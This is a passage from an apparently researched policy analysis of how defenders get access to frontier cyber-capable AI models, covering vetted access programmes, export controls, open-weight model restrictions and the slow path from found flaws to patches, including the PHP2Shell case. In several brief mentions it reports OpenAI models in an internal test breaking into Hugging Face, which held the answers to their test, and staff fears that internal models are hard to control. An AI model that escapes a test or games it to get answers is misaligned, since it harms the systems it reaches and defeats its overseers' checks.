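OpenAI's practice only partly fits this. The same announcement introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI gave first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In August OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, and in November it released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI also writes the criteria,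 checks the applicants and can end their access at its sole discretion.

The objection makes more sense if "centrally decide" means ranking defenders by importance. OpenAI does not rank them for its basic level of vetted access, and both a freelance researcher and a bank can apply. It does pick a small group for its most permissive models, much as Anthropic did. Anthropic has opened its strongest models to applicants, so the two companies' approaches are more alike than their statements in April suggested.

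### The charge that the labs are kingmakers

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described selective access as a new centre of power in the security industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A vendor that gets a model months before its rivals might find flaws and build products that they can't match, though the article left open whether this would happen.

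Selective access also lets the labs earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for general release. This gives them a reason to favour large customers, which are often also the ones that protect the most people. So when a lab approves a big cloud company, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was public benefit or future sales.

Secrecy makes such choices harder to judge. Anthropic named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It did not publish the full list in June either, citing security concerns (Tech Jack Solutions). A list of members would show attackers whose accounts are worth stealing. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Justin Beals, who runs the security start-up Strike Graph,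 objected that "opacity is not a security strategy" and called for continuous checks on members. Anthropic could answer part of this criticism without naming anyone, by publishing how many organisations it accepts and rejects in each country and industry.

### What the US government can do

The US government can overrule the labs, as it did in June with the export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees (DW). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). It described the safeguard problem behind the order as narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written explanation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls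 on 30 June.

An order based on nationality applies regardless of what a person does with the model, so the ban covered a Canadian power company as well as a foreign spy.

The government also uses these models. In April, two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview. At the time, the US military was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model. The agency helps to defend US systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep secret some flaws that a software maker would want to fix. The government, like the labs, would therefore have its own interests in deciding who gets access.

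### Proposals from IAPS and OpenAI

IAPS at first wanted the government mainly to support the labs' choices. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends that the government test models, fund defensive research and reward developers that prioritize important defenders. After Glasswing began, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* proposed a larger role for the government.

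Their main reason is that companies cannot see the classified intelligence about which systems hostile states are targeting. They also found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators were less involved in the labs' programmes than large technology firms were. The government has some software that Glasswing does not cover and only the government can fix. Price is another problem, as they estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

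Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House to set up a task force to identify which agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators most need access. Officials would then negotiate agreements with the leading labs. The agreements would cover cheaper models as well as the strongest, and would extend to future models so that priority users would not have to start again with each release. The government would also help the labs protect their models from theft.

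A negotiated agreement would protect a power company better than terms that a lab can end at will. But the proposal is about American security, so it would do little for defenders elsewhere. It would also shift some lobbying of the labs to the White House.

OpenAI followed on 21 October with *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint for using the head start, which it calls a "defender's window". OpenAI wants governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and invest in security. It also wants them to require AI developers, model hosts, companies that build services on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites its own models' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

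Such duties could make it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a model to break out of a test, but a government could impose all of them and still leave OpenAI to approve or reject every applicant. The blueprint also supports stronger public institutions that test models before release. Such an institution could set the criteria for access and hear appeals, while the labs continued to check applicants and watch for misuse. This would probably work better than leaving the whole decision to either side, because the labs can see how people use their models and rejected applicants need someone outside the labs to appeal to.

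### Small organisations and independent researchers

OpenAI's April action plan extends vetted access to smaller critical infrastructure providers through intermediaries, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. This suits a small hospital that could not use the model on its own, like the one in the last row of the scoring table. The $1 billion OpenAI has set aside for essential services covers other countries as well as the United States.

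Relying on intermediaries also concentrates risk. A security firm that uses a permissive model for hundreds of clients is a more valuable target than any one client. *Asymmetry by Design* gives the example of SolarWinds, a maker of IT management software. Attackers hid malicious code in one of its updates, which led to breaches at 18,000 organisations.

Independent researchers are in a weaker position than companies. IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access after a model's skill rises sharply, because there are many of them and they are hard to supervise. Anthropic already limits individuals to its lowest tier. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but it also denies fuller access to people who find flaws in other companies' software. IAPS suggests secure online labs where vetted researchers could use a strong model under supervision.

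### NATO, the EU and other countries

In June the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview, as SiliconANGLE noted. But ENISA had only been offered access and was still discussing the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. In September a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

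The evidence for NATO's access is weaker, and its access remains unconfirmed. Anthropic had not confirmed it when Tech Jack Solutions covered the June expansion. Techzine later listed NATO among the members but cited no statement from Anthropic or NATO. ENISA's case shows that a report of access can refer to an offer rather than a working account.

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer EU bodies access. It offered the Commission access to an earlier model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA later got GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, but got Mythos five months after its announcement (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). The US export controls explain part of the delay, because the government at first let only approved American organisations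 regain access to Mythos 5.

Defenders' whole head start may last only five months. By September, ENISA had Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. In November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Political pressure may have helped the EU get access. Thirty members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get it, and in August the Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of the most powerful models. According to The Next Web, the Commission has not disclosed whether either made a difference. The Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Testing by an agency can show European governments how dangerous a model is, but it does not give organizations such as a Spanish hospital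 access to the model.

American allies have noticed how much they depend on Washington. Before NATO's July summit, US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to reassure them that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI models, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. European companies are also developing their own military AI.

Countries with weaker ties to the United States have less influence. Enterprise DNA lists 14 countries outside the US with Glasswing members, most of them in Europe and none in Africa or Latin America. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than 15 countries in June's new group alone. A bank in Kenya still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to search for flaws in software that only Kenyan banks use. The bank could apply for vetted access, but another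 US order could suddenly end that access. It could avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one.

### If the labs keep their strongest models

All these rules assume that the labs will eventually share their best models with somebody. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control. Some of the sources thought the companies should stop training new models.

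Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but acknowledged that it might slow down or hold back. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's first point, because the models that caused it were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

If the leading labs stopped releasing stronger models, the effect on defenders would depend on how quickly other developers caught up. If open-weight developers kept their pace, attackers would have a free model as good as the best one available to defenders in about four to seven months, and defenders outside the labs would lose their head start. But open-weight developers might slow down, since they would no longer have new commercial models to learn from.

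A lab could still help by searching widely used software for flaws and reporting them or, as IAPS suggested, by running test attacks for other organisations. According to Mills, some people expect outside access to come through products for business, science and other fields. A product that scans code could give users much of a model's ability to find flaws. It would be less useful to a hospital with an intruder in its network, which would need a product built for investigations. If access came through products, the lab would decide what outsiders could do with its best model, as well as who could use it.

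## Would restricting open-weight models help defenders or hurt them?

If the leading labs kept their best models to themselves, open-weight models could become the strongest that most defenders and attackers can get, and governments would have more reason to restrict them. The effect on defenders would depend on the kind of restriction. A ban on using models that are already public would hurt lawful defenders and barely affect criminals. Slowing the release of much stronger open-weight models could help defenders, but the United States cannot do that alone because Chinese companies publish the best ones.

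| Restriction | What attackers would lose | What defenders would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on US organisations using Chinese models | Almost nothing, since criminals would ignore it | The strongest models they can run themselves |
| Ban on US developers publishing capable models | Little, as long as Chinese companies publish stronger ones | An alternative for teams that cannot use Chinese models |
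| Worldwide tests that stop the release of the most dangerous models | Future models that fail the tests, if every developer complies | The same models, unless they get access another way |
| Limits on chips for Chinese developers | Some capability in future models | The same capability, if they rely on those models |

### The case for limits

The provider of a commercial model can tighten its safeguards or close the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such control over copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in the company's July statement on open-weight models and added that their use is very difficult to monitor. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the US to develop more open models but agrees that users can often remove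 the safeguards easily.

Each release also shortens the defenders' head start, which is now about four to seven months. In the earlier worked example, where fixes take a month, defenders fix about 50% more flaws in seven months than in four. A limit on open-weight models that kept the head start close to seven months would therefore make a large difference.

The usual reply to proposals to restrict open-weight models is that it is too late. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though that model's predecessor needs about three large servers to run.

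Supporters of limits can answer that restricting future releases would still help defenders. Today's models become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws those models can find, but a stronger model could find others. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, so an open-weight model that did would give attackers a new capability. This argument is stronger for unknown flaws than for the exposed keys and missing patches behind most of this autumn's attacks, which today's models can already find.

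Monitoring may also protect less than supporters of restrictions hope. Uren describes a report by OALABS Research on a hacker with little apparent skill who used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of their usage policies. This is one case, and providers have since added stricter safeguards, but it suggests some attackers would move to commercial models if they could not get open ones.

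### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion into its systems with a Chinese open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a US ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the models that had blocked its work. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden flaws and compete with American ones, but warns that the harm from a ban may become visible only during an incident.

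Restricting open-weight models would probably hurt defenders less now than in July because of vetted access, but it would still badly hurt a team that has no approval or suddenly loses it.

Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that both commercial and open-weight models should be widely available. Saxe reasons that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so AI may improve defence more than attack. Attackers also prefer unmonitored models, so limits on commercial models fall mainly on defenders. Saxe would still monitor commercial models for abuse and respond quickly to it.

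Saxe concedes that releasing stronger American open-weight models would help attackers, but he considers it far more dangerous for companies across the democratic world to let Chinese models run commands on their servers. He imagines 80% of AI use in those countries depending on models that China indirectly controls. He also doubts that the US and China would cooperate well enough to stop the technology from spreading.

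Some of Saxe's reasoning looks weaker than it did in July. The OALABS hacker used commercial models, as did some of the attackers the NCSC described. That hacker gained a lot because he was unskilled, a case that Saxe's comparison with expert attackers leaves out. Saxe wrote that AI had not yet caused a sudden jump in attacks, but the NCSC reported a marked rise in November. Those attacks mostly used old weaknesses, though, and Saxe's main advice is to fix such weaknesses, including exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor sign-in and outdated software. His comparison of supply-chain risk with the risk from attackers is based on judgement rather than measurement.

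Siddharth Yadav, a fellow at ORF Middle East, wants governments to base national cyber defence on open models, fund their own and share the work of testing them. He argues that restricted programmes barely reach some countries, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available. Any list of approved organisations will also leave out some future victims, because nobody can predict who will be attacked next. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because it stored the answers to the models' test, and nobody drawing up a list of critical infrastructure would have anticipated that.

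Security teams have been able to apply for Anthropic's strongest models since October, so the gap is narrower than Yadav described. But the US government can still cut off foreign users, as it did in June. The harder problem is that few hospitals can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A national agency could run one for them. At the earlier rental estimate of $26,806 a month, a server shared by 50 hospitals would cost each hospital about $536 a month, plus a share of the staffing costs.

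Supporters of limits can reasonably reply that attackers can download the same model, and that countries with weak defences may suffer most because writing and installing fixes takes time. But this argument depends on the limit stopping the release. If an American rule left Chinese developers free to publish the model, a hospital in Nairobi would face the same attackers. If the rule also discouraged companies from hosting the model, the hospital would have more trouble getting it.

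American defenders have a related problem on classified and disconnected networks, which cannot reach an outside service. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, calls American open models "a defense asset" worth funding. Cory Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he declares a commercial interest in the access rules and test facilities he proposes. He also concedes that a malicious insider would choose a self-run model without safeguards. To address this, he proposes recording everything each approved defender does. Such monitoring works on a supervised government network but not for weights that anyone can download.

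### What the US has proposed and enacted

The release of Kimi K3 in July fuelled reports that the Trump administration might ban US companies from using Chinese open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that the US did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

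By mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would require companies to get a licence to deal with them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower approach that includes support for American competitors and bans on government purchases. The issue was still open on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

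A House bill from July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a similar power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such powers suit commercial models, which a provider can switch off. With open weights, the government could stop an American developer before publication, but a later order would not affect copies already on other people's machines.

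Another draft, the Great American AI Act, concentrates on information, with rules on transparency, serious-incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It would also give CAISI, which already tests Chinese open-weight models, a formal basis in law, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A separate bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

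Since 19 November, data centres that use advanced American chips have needed a licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule is meant to stop these companies from avoiding export limits by renting chips in other countries. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that such controls work only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The chip rule could slow the development of future Chinese models but cannot affect those already public.

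### What the companies and David Sacks want

On 24 July a coalition published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 companies behind it, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The companies asked for three kinds of help:

- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
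- public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests
- no premature restrictions on open models

They also want the law to target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs.

The signers acknowledge that developers cannot take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Many signers, including NVIDIA and Amazon, sell chips or computing services that become more valuable when customers run their own models. This commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but the companies offer no measurements showing that open release helps defenders more than attackers.

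Amodei agrees that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but he thinks broad access could just as easily favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. He wants models tested for this before release.

Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", but their public statements do not support this. OpenAI signed the coalition's letter and told Axios that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness". Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also agrees with Sacks that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about criminals.

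OpenAI and Anthropic both want rules that could affect open models. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on a model's capabilities, including evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. He also supports tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. These rules could benefit both labs, which sell closed models.

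Sacks raised a more specific objection in August, warning that voluntary standards could become law and that regulators might then hold open and closed models to the same safety requirements (Benzinga (2026)). If two models were equally good at hacking, the closed one might pass a test because its classifiers block attacks, while the open one might fail because users can remove its safeguards. The test would measure a real difference in risk, but requiring models to pass it could effectively ban capable open models.

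Amodei responds that nobody should prejudge the result, and that new training methods may make open models safer. He also accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Without China, the rule would mostly delay American open models while Chinese ones remained available, so Sacks's objection is strong unless the two countries reach an agreement. Another obstacle is that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules rely on testing methods that do not exist yet, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

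An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). An open-weight model that helped criminals carry out many small attacks might never meet that test. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

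### China's draft export controls

China may have more influence over the supply of open-weight models than the United States does. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and lists preventing misuse among its aims.

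The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so defenders could keep using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. A developer might still need permission to publish a new model that contains a listed technology, and officials could delay or refuse that permission. If each licence took a month, open-weight models would trail commercial ones by about five to eight months instead of four to seven.

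The draft also covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company that could not get a licence might therefore sell access to a model on its own servers. Foreign defenders would still be able to use the model, but without the privacy and independence of running it themselves.

*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the draft has not stopped every major release. A strict final version could lengthen the defenders' head start worldwide, which no American law can do alone. It could also give Chinese agencies time to use a new model before anyone else gets its weights.

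### Delaying a release

If a developer delays publishing a model's weights, defenders who already have an equally capable commercial model gain time to find flaws. The next table shows the result of the earlier formula for a four-month lag, again assuming defenders find 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

| Extra delay before the weights are public | Flaws removed if fixes take one month | Flaws removed if fixes take three months |
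|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 20% |
| Two weeks | 54% | 28% |
| One month | 59% | 36% |
| Three months | 74% | 59% |

In this calculation, a two-week delay like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3 adds five to eight percentage points, which is useful but small. A three-month delay would add much more, especially where fixes are slow.

Delaying a release helps defenders only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If one company waits three months but a competitor publishes after one, defenders gain one month. The company that waited also loses users to its competitor. A long delay would therefore need an agreement among the leading open-weight developers, or a licensing rule like China's that applies to most of them.

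The delay would hurt defenders who depend on open-weight models. If the length of task commercial models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, adding three months to a five-month lag would leave open-weight models able to handle tasks less than a third as long as the newest commercial model can, down from about half. The team in Nairobi would also have to wait, unless it got early access.

### Giving vetted defenders the model first

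Before publishing a model's weights, an open-weight developer could host the model on its own servers and give selected defenders access. The defenders would not receive the weights early, so a careless one could not leak them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about a month after launching the model, and a developer could reserve a similar period for the makers of widely used software.

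If fixes take three months, though, one month of early access to the new model is too short to find and fix a flaw before attackers get the weights. Early access would help most with products that update quickly, such as browsers. Many Western companies would also hesitate to search for flaws on a Chinese company's servers because of China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities to a ministry.

Commercial labs could reduce the need for open weights by making their own models easier to get in an emergency. OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes a "limited window" for improving defences. Its recommendations include giving defenders the labs' most capable response models during major incidents, along with funding and training (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Such access would have helped Hugging Face if approval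 took minutes rather than days. Ondrejka suggests measuring how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool, which would show whether the labs grant access that quickly.

The labs could also try to lengthen the lag themselves. Amodei believes distillation helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones. Anthropic announced new safeguards against it in October, including limits on how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation. If these worked, defenders would gain time without losing access to any published model. But Axios reports that some supporters of open models worry that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that developers built independently.

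### Publicly funded open models

American open-weight models would give banks, government agencies and others that cannot use Chinese models a better alternative. Governments could pay for the computing power and tests, as the coalition proposes. They could also give developers of open-weight models a legal safe harbour from some claims, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes.

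A government-funded open model that only matched the best Chinese open models would give attackers little they could not already download. A much more capable one would shorten defenders' head start, so a government that wants to help defenders should aim to match the best open models rather than the best commercial ones.

If a public project took a year to match today's best open-weight model, its model would be about 17 months behind the commercial models available by then. At the same doubling rate, it would handle tasks only about a twelfth as long as those the commercial models could handle. Funding a single model would therefore achieve little for demanding security work, and a government would have to keep paying for new versions.

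A quicker option would be to pay an American lab to publish the weights of an older model once Chinese open-weight models have caught up with it. They might already have caught up with Mythos 5 in hacking skill. Defenders would get an American model without waiting for a new one, and attackers would gain little. The lab would lose future sales and reveal technical details to competitors, so it would probably ask a high price. The government would also have to test the model first for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because Chinese models that match it in hacking may be less capable in biology.

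## What do defenders need besides access?

Another open-weight model or vetted account mainly gives defenders one more way to find flaws, and finding flaws may no longer be the hard part. Anthropic itself raised this objection in its first update on Project Glasswing, in May 2026. It wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. If that were true everywhere, giving more defenders a model would only add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be verified and fixed.

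The objection holds for most volunteer-run software and for many hospitals and utilities. It is much weaker for large software makers and hardly applies to a team that needs a model to investigate an intrusion.

### From suspected flaws to patches

Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say in its update how many of these flaws the partners had fixed.

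Its figures for open-source software are more complete. In a separate effort, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count of what happens to the suspected flaws. The table combines the May update with the latest count (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May, high or critical only | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
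|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The May reviewers, most from six outside security firms, agreed with the model far more often about whether a flaw existed than about how severe it was. They rated only 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws as high or critical. The later rows are not strict subsets of the earlier ones, because Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without review. By November it had sent 3,225 this way, and some may be false alarms.

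The last two columns allow a fair comparison over time. The May totals for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes that day's count. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because Anthropic added some 650 reports a month while maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws even if Anthropic stopped reporting new ones.

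The real wait is probably shorter, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, and the newest reports are only weeks old. The growth in reports would also look larger if Anthropic had not removed duplicates of its own findings in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck, an outside company, has also questioned some of the records. It found several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, perhaps because someone else had found them first. Anthropic's definition of "patched" excludes such cases.

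Work piles up at several points between finding a flaw and patching it. By November, about 28,000 suspected flaws had been neither reviewed nor sent directly to a maintainer. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers, partly for lack of capacity and partly because some were already known. Maintainers had responded to about seven in ten reports, so they know about most of the reported flaws that remain unpatched.

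### What each stage takes

Validation includes proving that a flaw is real, judging its severity, checking whether a fix already exists and writing a report that a maintainer can use. False alarms are less of a problem than they were. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, and Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated". Anthropic still calls human review the slowest step in its own process. Somebody has to check every finding, even if nearly all of them are real. Models can do much of the validation work, though the public versions may refuse to build an exploit.

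The next stage is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainers. The finder usually waits 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A model can draft the report and spot duplicates, but it cannot increase the number of maintainers. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

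Models can also write fixes. Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, about one in seven at the time, so it leaves out the slowest. Companies patch their own code faster because they can change it without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model.

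Testing takes longer when other software depends on the code, because a fix can close a flaw and still break a program that relied on the old behaviour. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Models can write and run tests, but a supplier cannot reproduce every customer's set-up, so careful customers test the patch again.

Finally, someone has to install the patch. An AI tool can help list which machines run the affected software, but it can't make a hospital's image server safe to restart during surgery. If the hospital can restart that server on only one night a month, a patch waits about two weeks on average, however quickly a model produced it. Some old industrial equipment can't be patched at all, so its operators have to protect it in other ways, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

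These delays are dangerous because attackers have become faster. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October, two critical PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, tested nearly all of these stages in public.

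Defenders can find bugs and still leave them unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the code because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years.

Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits for two flaws in PHP. They identified the flaws in August and had access to restricted OpenAI models through Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that,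 with one of the flaws, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind if a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, and later treat that data as valid.

A shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus slowed work on one of the PHP flaws for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Meanwhile, the PHP Foundation worked privately with the largest web hosts so they could protect their servers before the public release.

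Critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked one day before the planned patch release (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026). The PHP project published the patches early, on 21 October. One developer submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep (PHP Architect, *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22*, 2026), and Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages (EconoTimes, *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026).

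Many organisations were not ready to install PHP's security patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Many websites shut down as a precaution, and several European governments took servers offline.

Some attackers did not need the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread attempts began soon after the release.

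The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. In late October, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers, and the exploits strangers had posted online did not seem to work. Krazit thinks the disclosure process broke down at the decisive moment, while Whittaker thinks it largely worked. Whittaker's view fits the outcome better, because defenders lost about a day to the leak after months of preparation. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle that, because the shutdowns and hurried patching may have contributed to it.

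The work also continued long after the news coverage. The release covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run outdated versions. PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and office appliances whose owners may never update them. Sanabria considers these devices low-risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them.

The case only partly supports the objection. People and procedures determined how long the repair took. But the bugs had been in the code for two years, and nobody treated them as urgent until researchers with a capable model showed what an attacker could do with them.

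### Two plans for using the time

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that restricting access to a model gains time but does not determine how anyone uses that time. They compare the restriction to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine before the lockdown ends.

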